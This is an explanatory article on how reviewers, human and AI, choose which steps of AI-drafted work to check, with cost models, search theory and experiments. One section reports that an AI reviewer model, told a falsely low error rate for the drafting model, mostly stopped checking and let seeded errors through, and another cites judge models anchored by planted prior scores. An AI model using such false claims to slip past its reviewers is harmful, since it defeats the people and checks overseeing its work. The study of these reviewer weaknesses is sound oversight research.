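# Errors in the steps reviewers judge unimportant when they check AI-drafted reasoning

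## What selective checking is and what it leaves out

Selective checking means examining some parts of a piece of work closely and accepting the rest as they stand. Auditors, engineers, editors and referees of mathematical papers have long worked this way, because checking everything can take nearly as much effort as doing the work again. The practice matters more now that AI systems draft calculations, computer code and proofs faster than people can read them. People still do much of the checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on human evaluation. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) collects self-reports from users of language models, of whom 51 per cent say they check the output selectively, depending on the situation, and 38 per cent say they always check it. Whether selective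 checking works depends on how often the unchecked parts contain errors and how much harm those errors do.

Suppose a town wants to replace its street lamps with LED lamps, and an AI system drafts the cost estimate. The system takes the number of lamps from the town's inventory (1,200) and the price per lamp from a supplier's quote (£300), and multiplies them to get £360,000. It assumes each lamp takes 1.5 hours of labour at £80 an hour, which comes to £144,000. It adds £30,000 for hiring a lift truck and £6,000 for disposing of the old lamps at £5 each, then 10 per cent for unexpected costs, for a total of £594,000. The council has £650,000 to spend. An engineer with half an hour to spare checks the price against the quote, asks a contractor about the hours, and adds up the total again. All three are right, and the estimate goes to the council.

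A *step* is any part of the work that someone could check separately, such as a figure, a formula or an assumption, or in other kinds of work a file or a lemma. The estimate has ten steps, and the seven that the engineer did not select for close checking are the *remainder*. An error still present when the council accepts the estimate is an *escaped error*. A step is *load-bearing* if its failure would change the conclusion or decision based on the work.

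The conclusion depends on the lamp count. If the inventory predates the last two housing estates and the town really has 1,500 lamps, every line of the estimate grows by a quarter and the total becomes £742,500, far more than the council has. The lamp count is also among the steps left unchecked. So is the disposal fee, but doubling it would add only £6,600 to the total and would not change anyone's decision.

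### Three judgements that reviewers run together

The engineer probably skipped the lamp count because it came straight out of the inventory, and copying a number is the sort of thing software gets right. The count surely didn't seem unimportant, since it drives almost everything else. The disposal fee got no attention because £6,000 hardly matters either way. A reviewer can thus skip a step as unimportant, because an error there would matter little, or as routine, because an error seems unlikely. Errors also differ in how easily they show. Anyone with a calculator can expose a wrong total, but a count of 1,200 looks the same on the page whether the town has 1,200 lamps or 1,500.

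People who work with AI give both reasons for skipping. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed twelve regular users before running an experiment on checking. One of them held back from using AI output directly when a task was high-priority, which is a judgement about stakes. Another described a judgement about reliability: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The seventeen software developers whom Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* showed a similar mixture. One read the key areas of a change first and the smaller things afterwards. Several treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Where they did not know a software library at all, some simply trusted the AI, which is a judgement about neither stakes nor likelihood. (Twelve of the seventeen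 worked for one company, so the mixture may differ elsewhere.)

Different evidence should reopen each kind of skipped step. If someone rechecks a batch of copied figures and finds mistakes, that casts doubt on the judgement that the figures are "surely right", but not on the judgement that they don't matter. News that the budget is tighter than expected casts doubt on the second judgement but not the first. Researchers use the term *automation complacency* for checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants, which is an error in judging how likely mistakes are. A reviewer who judges the system's reliability correctly can still be wrong about which of its figures the decision depends on.

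Fields with formal risk management assess the likelihood of harm separately from its severity. ICH (2023), the international council that harmonises technical rules for medicines, treats risk as the combination of the two. *The Failure Space of Clinical Trials* reports that the council's guideline on good clinical practice has trial sponsors weigh likelihood, detectability and impact. Reliability engineers do something similar in failure mode and effects analysis, a worksheet method from the late 1950s. Some versions rate each of the three factors and multiply the ratings.

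### The expected loss

The same multiplication works for the street lamps. For each step, take the chance that it contains an error, the chance that the error escapes if it is there, and the cost if it escapes. Multiply the three and add up the results:

Expected loss = sum over all steps of (chance of error) × (chance it escapes) × (cost if it escapes)

The costs below are invented, but the other two columns are at least partly based on evidence. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) puts human error at 1 to 5 per cent for simple but non-trivial actions such as writing a formula, and reports errors in an average of 3.9 per cent of cells across fourteen laboratory studies. In nine experiments on inspection, people found about 60 per cent of the errors, so a checked step gets an escape chance of 0.4. An unchecked step gets 1, which pessimistically assumes that nobody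 will notice the error later. These rates come from people working on spreadsheets, and an AI system's error rate could be far lower or higher depending on the task, so only the structure of the calculation carries over to AI-drafted reasoning.

| Step | Checked | Chance of error | Chance it escapes | Cost if it escapes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lamps | no | 4% | 1 | £150,000 | £6,000 |
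| Price per lamp | yes | 4% | 0.4 | £100,000 | £1,600 |
| Cost of lamps (product) | no | 1% | 1 | £100,000 | £1,000 |
| Hours per lamp | yes | 10% | 0.4 | £50,000 | £2,000 |
| Hourly rate | no | 4% | 1 | £20,000 | £800 |
| Cost of labour (product) | no | 1% | 1 | £50,000 | £500 |
| Truck hire | no | 4% | 1 | £10,000 | £400 |
| Disposal | no | 4% | 1 | £5,000 | £200 |
| Allowance for surprises | no | 4% | 1 | £20,000 | £800 |
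| Total | yes | 1% | 0.4 | £100,000 | £400 |

The expected loss is £13,700, of which £9,700 comes from the remainder. Without any checking it would be £19,700, so the engineer's half hour of checking reduced it by £6,000. Checking the lamp count instead of the total would have reduced it to £10,700.

The sum counts the damage from each error separately, but real errors can cancel or compound. Even when the average is modest, the chance of at least one error can be large. If errors are independent, this estimate has about a one in four chance of containing at least one error that checking missed. For a chain of a hundred cells with a 1 per cent error rate and no checking, the chance is 63 per cent.

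The worse problem is that the sum depends on the same judgements it was meant to correct. An engineer who misjudges the disposal fee will enter the wrong figure in the cost column and get a total that looks sound but includes the error.

### How a minor step comes to matter

The conclusion can turn out to depend on the disposal fee in three ways. First, it may have depended on the fee all along. Suppose the old lamps contain mercury, and a licensed firm charges £50 for each one instead of £5. The total is then £653,400, and the project no longer fits the budget. The engineer saw that disposal was 1 per cent of the total and assumed that any error in it would be small too. With a realistic cost of £60,000 in the table, the expected loss from disposal rises from £200 to £2,400, second only to the lamp count.

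The step, or something around it, can also change after the review. Suppose the council cuts the budget to £600,000. The estimate still fits, but just doubling the fee would now push the total to £600,600. The engineer's judgement was sound at the time but no longer holds, and nobody will find out unless someone reopens the estimate.

The remaining possibility is that later work builds on the step. A county officer looking for a disposal price finds £5 in an approved estimate and uses it for 60,000 lamps. If the true price is £50, the county is short by £2.7 million because of a figure that the first reviewer reasonably ignored. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses the term "contamination" for the same problem in long runs of AI work, where the system retains a faulty state and reuses it. If one such error influences several later events, that is a "cascade". *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet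 Failure* (2026), a study of published spreadsheet disasters, also raises concerns about reuse, and points out that a correct AI-generated formula may be correct everywhere people reuse it. Likewise, an incorrect formula may repeat its error everywhere people reuse it.

### How an error gets past a reviewer

So far the escape chance has been a single number, but errors can escape in three ways. An error is *unexamined* if nobody looked at the step, *missed* if someone looked at the step but did not see the error, and *dismissed* if someone saw the error and judged it minor. Only unexamined errors are strictly failures in selecting which steps to check.

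Radiology has a close precedent. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine tracked the eyes of radiologists who were searching chest X-rays for nodules. They classed a missed nodule as a search error if the radiologist's eyes never landed on it, a recognition error if the eyes rested there for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if they rested there longer. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* puts the shares at about 30, 25 and 45 per cent, so the radiologists had looked at most of the nodules they missed. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the traditional view as roughly a third each. The line between recognition and decision errors is shaky because, as *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* objects, it depends on a single cut-off in viewing time, and some abnormalities take longer to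 recognise than others.

For AI-drafted work, the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closest. Thirty-six people used an AI coding agent on short Python tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a *seeded error*, one the researchers had planted to measure detection, but still passed the supplied checks. In a billing task, for instance, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error, and neither would a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

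Of 71 such tasks, 43 ended with the defect still in place. In six of the 43, the participant relied only on the supplied check. In 23 they checked in a generic way, such as asking the agent to "check" its code, and in five they tested for some other risk. Those 34 are closest to "unexamined", though some of the participants may well have read the faulty line. In five more, the participant's own test produced output that exposed the defect, but they did not understand it, so the defect was clearly "missed". In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to repair it, which fits none of the three labels. Confidence was not a reliable sign that the code was correct, since across all 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that it met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 cases.

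*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) describes a biologist who dismissed a sign of an error. The study had ten biologists analyse their own tissue images with Claude Science, an AI workbench made by Anthropic. One of them looked at some suspiciously large cells that the AI had flagged and concluded, "Okay, these are just big cells." But the AI had chosen an unsuitable method for drawing the boundaries between cells. The same biologist later named large cells as a reason to question a result.

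Checking every step therefore removes only one of the ways errors get through. In the spreadsheet experiments that *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reviews, inspectors looked at every formula, yet individuals found only 50 to 60 per cent of the seeded errors. Reviewers can also miss omissions, because there is no step to check. If the street-lamp estimate leaves out the cost of closing lanes to traffic, no line in it is wrong. Panko describes an experiment in which people modelled the cost of building a wall, and 53 per cent of their errors were omissions. He attributes the high share to the task's wording, but adds that reviewers are generally bad at noticing what is missing.

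### What would measure the errors in the remainder

The most direct method is to recheck every step. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), people labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 AI-written solutions to mathematics problems and found 780 of the steps wrong. The models and the error rate are now out of date, but a full set of labels shows where the errors were, regardless of which steps anyone had judged important.

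A *random audit* takes less work than checking every step. Someone draws steps at random, regardless of how important they seem, and checks those fully. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) includes something close to one, with an automated verifier in place of the human reviewer. Experts blindly reviewed 100 of the 14,274 claims the verifier had accepted, 89 drawn at random and 11 chosen because a second AI judge had disputed them. Two of the 89 were wrong, as were three of the 11. After weighting to correct for the extra disputed claims, an estimated 3.2 per cent of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 450, with a wide margin (0.7 to 6.7 per cent). None of the five errors was a fabrication. One gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170, the sort of detail a hurried reader would accept without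 checking.

Seeded errors measure the chance that an error escapes review. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors and also report 30 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which 20 remain. This inference holds only if the seeded errors resemble the real ones and lie in the same places. Panko suggests having several inspectors work separately instead. If one finds twelve errors, another finds ten, and six are on both lists, then the second inspector caught half of the first's errors. This suggests that there are twenty errors in all, four of which neither inspector has seen. But if both inspectors skip the lamp count, comparing their lists can't show whether it contains errors.

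The errors that reviewers report in ordinary work have the same problem. They come from the steps that reviewers chose to open, so finding no errors in three of ten steps doesn't show whether the other seven are correct. The number of reported errors also depends on how much effort reporting takes. *Bias in the Loop* describes an experiment in which participants who had to type in a corrected value whenever they flagged an AI error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions.

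In an ideal study, reviewers would rate the importance of every step in AI-drafted quantitative work, then check whichever steps they chose. Someone else would recheck every step and compare the ratings with where the errors were. A limited search of the literature found no such study. The closest study it found, by Hugie and colleagues, asked biologists to rate how necessary inspection would be at each of ten stages of analysis, and they called it essential in 75 of 100 ratings. Two of the researchers also coded how closely the biologists had looked, and more than half of the coded inspections were glances. But the biologists gave their ratings after the session, some rated stages they had never reached, and nobody audited whether the results were correct. An earlier study, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023), followed 52 sequences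 of checking, 39 of which involved errors, and focused on whether analysts turned to the AI's procedure or to the data.

Evidence on the central question is therefore indirect. One usually has to infer what reviewers thought important from which steps they opened, but they may have skipped a step they thought important because it seemed safe or seemed like someone else's job. In the pilot for Hugie and colleagues' study, a biologist set aside the drawing of cell boundaries, on which all the later measurements depend, saying that others would scrutinise it more.

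## Financial briefs: an AI reviewer decides which figures to look up

Researchers can read from a log which steps an AI reviewer opened, whereas with human reviewers they often have to infer this. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had one AI model check short financial briefs drafted by another. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for the quarter ending in June 2026, nine figures in all. A draft was either correct or contained one seeded error, such as a figure from an earlier period, another company's figure or a pair of swapped digits. The companies' filings were newer than the models' training data, so the reviewer couldn't remember the right answers.

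The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model made by Anthropic. It had a tool that showed one line of one company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered every figure in the brief. In the prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and an error that reached the client counted as 600 minutes. Checking everything took 27 minutes, which was less than the expected loss from checking nothing whenever the chance of an error in the draft was above 27/600, or 4.5 per cent.

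### What the reviewer opened

Lijo first fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewer 25 faulty drafts at each level. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. A single lookup chosen at random would have hit the faulty line 15 per cent of the time, compared with the reviewer's 32 per cent. Part of this advantage may come from clues in the draft. When a figure belongs to another company, the same number appears twice in the brief. With at least one lookup, the reviewer caught 89 per cent of these errors, compared with between 44 and 67 per cent for the other kinds.

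In the next part, Lijo told the reviewer the drafter's true error rate and let it choose how much to check. In 96 per cent of 120 reviews, it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2 per cent, it checked nothing in three in four reviews. At 5 per cent, it checked every line in 54 per cent of reviews, and at 10 per cent or higher it did so in every review. The reviewer followed the arithmetic in its prompt and often wrote it out.

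But the arithmetic only compared checking nothing with checking everything. At an error rate of 5 per cent, checking nothing leads to an expected loss of 30 minutes, and checking everything takes 27. A single lookup takes 3 minutes and leaves 68 per cent of the errors in place, for a total of about 23 minutes. The saving is small, and under a minute at an error rate of 2 per cent. Left to itself, then, this reviewer decided whether to check the brief as a whole and hardly checked selectively at all.

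That decision is easy to manipulate. Lijo gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 30 per cent of which contained an error, but told it that the drafter's error rate was 3 per cent, which is just below the break-even point instead of well above it. The reviewer made about 7 fewer lookups per draft than when it knew the true rate, and in 29 of the 40 reviews it made none. Nine of the 12 faulty drafts, or 22.5 per cent of all the briefs, kept a wrong figure, against none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Based on the times given in the prompt, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused an expected loss of 135 minutes later.

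In a third version, Lijo's prompt again gave the error rate as 3 per cent, but warned the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. The warning helped little, if at all. The reviewer still made 7 fewer lookups, and 17.5 per cent of the briefs went out wrong. That was two fewer briefs than without the warning, a difference that could easily be chance. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3 per cent figure unverified and then checked nothing.

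Across the three versions, 16 errors escaped, and all 16 were unexamined, meaning the reviewer never looked at a line that would have exposed them. In the other 20 reviews of faulty drafts, the reviewer looked at such a line and corrected the error every time. Radiologists, by contrast, had looked at most of the nodules they missed, and people who supervise machines also miss problems they have looked at. The task helps explain the difference, because a lookup showed the reviewer the right number and it only had to notice that the draft had a different one. When errors are that easy to recognise, whether they are caught depends almost entirely on which steps the reviewer checks.

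The failed warning has a parallel in work on AI models that grade other models' output. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts, sometimes with a note that an earlier evaluation had given the text a low score, which the researchers had actually drawn at random. Seven of the eight models gave lower marks when they saw the note. A warning to disregard it did not reduce the effect in the one setting where the researchers tried this, though it improved accuracy in a separate test on industry data. Removing the misleading information may work better than warning about it. Lijo cites a study of AI code review by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which removing such information restored the reviewers' ability to find errors.

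These numbers are limited evidence because they come from one reviewer model and a small, single-author study of 540 sessions, run at a list price of $9.27. Lijo fixed the hypotheses and analysis before the main run but did not register them with an outside body. The prompt stated the costs, and a reviewer that had to judge for itself how bad an error would be might behave differently. The study had no human subjects.

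The perfect record on examined lines may also be partly due to the errors being seeded. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on hardware designs, twelve models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones in the same designs. This may be because an artificial bug changes a single visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that an AI system wrote to look right. Lijo planned to compare the seeded errors with the drafter's natural ones, but the drafter (Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model) made none in 140 briefs.

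That clean record counts against having the reviewer always check everything. In another part of the study, Lijo told the reviewer nothing about the drafter's record. The reviewer looked up every line of 20 drafts and found nothing to correct. Drafting and review together took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model write the brief alone, and cost 2.2 times as much. At these prices, skipping the review would have been reasonable, although it takes about 67 clean audits to justify doing so.

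### Why over-trust is faster and worse

Lijo explains the results with a model of checking as a search. If an error is present, the reviewer takes k minutes on average to find it, and the chance of having found it after v minutes is

Chance of detection = 1 − exp(−v/k)

With k = 5, five minutes of checking finds 63 per cent of errors, ten minutes 86 per cent and fifteen minutes 95 per cent. Each further five minutes finds 63 per cent of the remaining errors, so checking finds fewer errors as it goes on but never finds them all.

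How long should it go on? Let q be the chance that the draft contains an error, c the cost if the error escapes and R the cost of repairing it if the reviewer finds it. At the start, a minute of checking finds an error with a probability of roughly q/k, and each find saves c − R. The first minute is therefore worth spending only if q(c − R)/k is greater than 1, which means that q has to be above a threshold:

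Break-even error rate = k / (c − R)

Lijo's example has k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, which gives a threshold of 0.85 per cent. (The experiment's threshold of 4.5 per cent is different because it applies to a choice between checking nothing and checking all nine lines.) A draft that is less likely than this 0.85 per cent to be wrong isn't worth checking. For any other draft, the reviewer should keep checking until the chance of an undetected error has fallen to 0.85 per cent.

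The best checking time is about 12 minutes if 10 per cent of drafts are wrong and about 4 minutes if 2 per cent are wrong, but in both cases 0.85 per cent of the briefs go out with an error. A better drafter therefore saves the reviewer time without making the finished briefs more accurate, until its drafts are so good that nobody needs to check them.

All of this assumes the reviewer knows the error rate. Suppose 10 per cent of drafts are wrong but the reviewer believes it is 1 per cent. The reviewer then checks for less than a minute instead of 12, and 8.5 per cent of the briefs go out wrong. Timing the work would show a saving of about 12 minutes per brief, but not the expected loss of 46 minutes from the extra errors. The net loss is 33.5 minutes. In general, as long as the reviewer still checks a little, underestimating the error rate by a factor of m loses k(m − 1 − ln m) minutes. Overestimating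 it tenfold loses only 7 minutes here, so a reviewer who is unsure of a drafter's error rate should choose a high estimate.

The exact figures depend on the detection curve, which fits the experiment only loosely. Lijo estimated k at 3.1 lookups, which predicts that three lookups should catch 62 per cent of the errors, but the reviewer caught 48 per cent. There were also only nine lines to search, so a full check caught every error and left no residue of 0.85 per cent. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this fit, because Lijo proves that for any detection curve, a reviewer who believes the error rate is lower never has reason to check more. Over-trust can therefore save time, but it can't reduce the number of errors that escape.

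Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, independently reached a similar result, and their model also produces sudden switches. Their worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system and check the output, or delegate it without checking. A tiny difference in the worker's skill at checking can change which option is best. Overestimating the AI system's success rate even slightly, at 70 per cent instead of the true 65, also widened the range of workers who delegate too much and produce worse results for their employer.

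In their model, though, the harm doesn't require any mistaken belief. The worker weighs the effort of checking against their own losses from an error, but the employer may lose much more. By Lijo's formula, if only 60 of the 600 minutes fall on the reviewer, the break-even error rate rises from 0.85 to 10 per cent. The reviewer would then have no selfish reason to check a draft with a one in eleven chance of being wrong.

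### Dividing the time among several steps

In Lijo's experiment, errors in all nine figures were equally serious, so the reviewer could misjudge how likely an error was but not which figures mattered. In most real work, steps differ in both likelihood of error and importance, as with the lamp count and the disposal fee, and the reviewer has to divide limited time between them.

The mathematics for this comes from the Second World War, when the mathematician Bernard Koopman studied how the US Navy should distribute its effort when searching for an object at sea, such as a submarine. Koopman (1957) published a reworked version of the theory. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, sets out the derivation for two regions and then for any number of them. The searcher knows how likely the object is to be in each region, and detection follows the same exponential curve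 as in Lijo's model. The best plan puts no effort into a region if the probability that the object is there falls below a threshold, which depends on the total effort available.

When this model is applied to checking, steps take the place of regions. Each step has a weight w, the chance that it contains an error multiplied by the loss if the error escapes. (Strictly, one should subtract the effort of repair, but that is usually small.) After v minutes of checking, the expected loss left in the step is w × exp(−v/k). The reviewer wants to minimize the total remaining loss across all steps.

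The next minute always does the most good on the step with the largest remaining loss. A sensible reviewer therefore starts with the heaviest step and works on it until its remaining loss has fallen to the weight of the second heaviest, then divides the time between those two, and so on. When the time runs out, all the steps that received any have the same remaining loss. Call it θ. Then

Minutes for a step = k × ln(w/θ) if w is greater than θ, and otherwise 0

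A reviewer spends time on a step only if its weight exceeds the threshold θ, which is lower for a reviewer with more time. If some steps take longer to check than others, the quantity to compare is w/k, the loss that the first minute of checking would remove. A quick check of a step with moderate weight can then be a better use of time than a slow check of a step with high weight.

Suppose the reviewer has 20 minutes for three steps, with k = 5 minutes for each and weights of 30, 10 and 1. The first step gets all of the first 5.5 minutes, and the first two share the remaining time equally. The third gets nothing, because the reviewer would need more than 28.5 minutes before spending any time on it. The middle columns below show the result. The last three columns show what happens if the reviewer has misjudged the third step and its weight is really 30.

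| Step | Weight as judged | Minutes | Loss left | Loss left if the third weighs 30 | Best minutes in that case | Loss left with those minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 12.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Second | 10 | 7.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 30.0 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Total | 41 | 20 | 5.7 | 34.7 | 20 | 16.4 |

(The totals come from unrounded figures.)

If the weights are right, checking reduces the expected loss from 41 to 5.7, and no other way of spending the 20 minutes does better. The third step is still entirely unchecked. Even the best allocation leaves something unchecked when time is short, so an unchecked step is not evidence that the reviewer did a bad job. The third step accounts for only 1.0 of the 5.7. Most of the loss comes from the two steps that the reviewer did check, because checking misses some errors.

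If the third step really weighs 30, the loss is 34.7. A reviewer who knew the true weights would still face a loss of 16.4, because work with two heavy steps is riskier. The misjudged weight adds the other 18.2, more than three times the expected loss in the original case. The reviewer would not discover the mistake during the review, because they never open the step.

Search theorists have run into the same problem. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, points out that Koopman's kind of plan maximises the searcher's own estimate of the chance of success, while the true chance depends on where the object is. In one of Hong's examples, there are two cells, and the searcher thinks the object is more likely to be in the first. The second cell gets no effort until the total passes a certain amount, so an object there has no chance of being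 found before then. With enough time, the searcher will almost certainly find the object unless the plan completely excludes its true location, but a reviewer with 20 minutes can't count on having enough time. A cleverer formula wouldn't avoid the problem, since Hong shows that a plan with the best true chance at every moment would have to put all its effort where the object is, which the searcher would need to know already.

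The remainder also grows as drafts get longer. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculated what happens when a reviewer checks five randomly chosen claims in a document that contains two false ones. The document passes 22 per cent of the time if it has 10 claims and 88 per cent of the time if it has 80. Assuming that half of all documents are error-free, they found that passing the check raises the chance that a 10-claim document is error-free from 50 to 82 per cent, but only to 53 per cent for an 80-claim document. To keep that chance at 80 per cent or higher, the reviewer has to check 5 claims out of 10 but 40 out of 80. These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every false claim and that all claims matter equally. A reviewer who is good at spotting risky claims would do better, and one with a blind spot could do worse.

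Koopman's rule assumes an exponential curve, which is itself restrictive. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered the curve fairly realistic for many military searches but not for some other uses, and extended the theory to other curves. The exponential curve probably fits badly when a reviewer compares a figure with a filing, because a single lookup can settle the matter. The reviewer should then treat each step as a single check of fixed length and begin with those that remove the most expected loss per minute. Steps with a low weight for the time they take still go unchecked, and a reviewer who misjudges a weight still skips the wrong ones.

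The reviewer can take uncertainty about the weights into account. Suppose the third step probably weighs 1 but might weigh 30. If the chance that it weighs 30 is more than about 5 per cent, its expected weight is above the threshold of 2.3, and it should get some of the 20 minutes. Spending five minutes on it would raise the expected loss by 2.4 if the step weighs 1, and lower it by 15.9 if it weighs 30.

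## Process-control simulations: operators verify part of a machine's diagnosis

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology logged which steps human checkers opened well before anyone did so with AI reviewers. In their experiments, a participant looks after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The system runs by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. Then an alarm goes off and an automated aid names the fault. The participant can accept the diagnosis and order the repair, or first check it against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the last few minutes.

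These readings are hidden until the participant clicks on a tank or flow meter, which shows its value for ten seconds. The software logs each click. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings someone needs to confirm each diagnosis. The checking score is the share of those readings that the participant opens before ordering the repair. It runs from 0, for someone who accepts the diagnosis without checking any of them, to 1, for someone who checks them all.

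These simulations measure selective checking directly. Every fault yields a score, including the many that the aid diagnoses correctly, and researchers don't have to infer what participants skipped or rely on their memory of it. But a click only shows that a value was on the screen, not that the participant took it in.

The experiments also cover only one reason for skipping a step. A reading needed to confirm a diagnosis is never minor, so participants who don't open it presumably skip it because the aid is usually right. The results therefore apply to steps that people skip because they seem routine, and provide little evidence about steps that people skip because they seem unimportant.

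### What missed alarms taught

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who ignored the instructions. The students learned to diagnose faults by hand in a four-hour session, then trained with the diagnostic aid. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, it failed during training by raising no alarm for two of the ten faults. Every diagnosis it gave in training was correct.

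The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last. During the first nine, participants opened 60 per cent of the relevant readings on average. After the misdiagnosis, 17 of the 23 participants (74 per cent) ordered the wrong repair. Following a wrong automated recommendation is called a *commission error*. Participants who avoided it had checked more while the aid was working correctly, opening 89 per cent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who made it.

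The missed alarms in training made people more careful about alarms, but not about diagnoses. Participants who had experienced them checked the plant more often in the minutes before a fault than those who had only heard the warning (19 clicks a minute against 14). When the aid first failed to raise an alarm in the test, 18 per cent of the experienced group overlooked the fault, compared with 80 per cent of the warned group. At the second missed alarm, having now experienced one, the warned group did almost as well, with 22 per cent overlooking the fault. When checking a diagnosis, the two groups opened about the same share of readings, and they followed the false diagnosis about equally often.

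An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, had the reverse result. After the aid gave false diagnoses in training, participants checked diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the plant any more closely between alarms.

This may not be a failing. Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable for operators to distinguish between functions that differ in reliability, and the missed alarms were evidence about alarms. Similarly, someone who catches an AI system in an arithmetic slip may be right to go on trusting its quotations. But the participants lacked good evidence that the diagnoses were safe to accept. Before the false one, the warned group had seen 21 correct diagnoses in a row, ten in training and eleven in the test. An aid that gets one diagnosis in ten wrong would produce such a run 11 per cent of the time. With only 23 participants,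 the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest transfer of caution from one function to the other.

### Opening every reading was not enough

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people can still make mistakes when checking a diagnosis even if they open all the readings. In the first of two experiments, 14 students diagnosed faults by hand and 42 worked with one of three aids, which differed in how much of the repair they automated. This time the researchers separated the readings that were strictly necessary to confirm a diagnosis from those that were only useful. The simplest faults required two readings and the medium ones three or four. The hardest required two readings plus two interventions in the plant, to tell apart two possible causes.

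As the session went on, participants opened fewer of the useful readings but kept opening the necessary ones, 93.5 per cent of them on average. This was nearly ideal selective checking, since they dropped readings they could do without. The share of necessary readings opened fell as checks became more laborious, from 97.6 per cent for the simplest faults to 91.1 per cent for the hardest. On the hardest faults, the group with the most automated aid tended to open the readings but skip the interventions. If the aid had picked the wrong one of the two possible causes, such a check would have been unlikely to expose the error, even with a high percentage of readings opened.

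Then the aid gave its first false diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 participants followed it. Of the 14 working by hand, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Seven of the 18 had skipped something necessary, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid. At most 35 of the 42 can have made a complete check, so at least 31 per cent of those who made one (11 of 35) still ordered the wrong repair.

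In the log, participants who caught the false diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults. Those who followed it spent no longer than usual, possibly because nothing on the screen surprised them.

To find out whether they had noticed the contradiction, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students. (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, had published a first account of it in 2010.) As soon as a participant had accepted or rejected a false diagnosis at the end of the session, the simulation stopped and a questionnaire asked which readings the participant had opened and what they had shown. Eleven people had followed the diagnosis, for three different reasons:

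- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right. In fact it was much lower.
- One had opened them all, reported the contradiction correctly and followed the aid anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

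Six of the errors were unexamined, four were missed and one was dismissed. Of the 77 people who rejected the false diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings. This supports inattention as an explanation, which might be weak if everyone forgot readings so quickly.

| Experiment | People using the aid | Readings opened while the aid was right | Followed the false diagnosis | Of these, had opened everything needed |
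|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 23 | 60% of relevant ones | 17 | about a fifth |
| 2012, first | 42 | 93.5% of necessary ones | 18 | 11 |
| 2012, second | 88 | 92.0% or 97.4% of necessary ones, depending on the group | 11 | 5 |

The percentages in the third column don't all measure the same thing, because "relevant" readings can include some that a participant didn't need. The last column is evidence against the idea that looking at the readings is enough to catch an error. It also contrasts most sharply with the results for the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment, which corrected every error it looked at. The students' task was harder than the reviewer's, because they had to know what a reading implied about a valve.

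The aid still reduced errors overall. In the first of the 2012 experiments, participants faced 19 faults while the aid was available, and it diagnosed 18 of them correctly. On those 18, participants with the aid were right almost every time, and those without it were right about 91 per cent of the time. Across all 19, participants with the aid averaged fewer than one wrong diagnosis each, compared with about 1.7 for those without it. The aid prevented many scattered errors, but its one false diagnosis led a large part of the group to make the same error.

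### One early failure

In the second experiment, half of the participants received a false diagnosis on their first fault. Only 2 of these 44 followed the false diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 for whom the aid had always been right until then. These numbers are small, but participants who had seen the early failure also checked more thoroughly. Among those who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, participants with the early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0 per cent.

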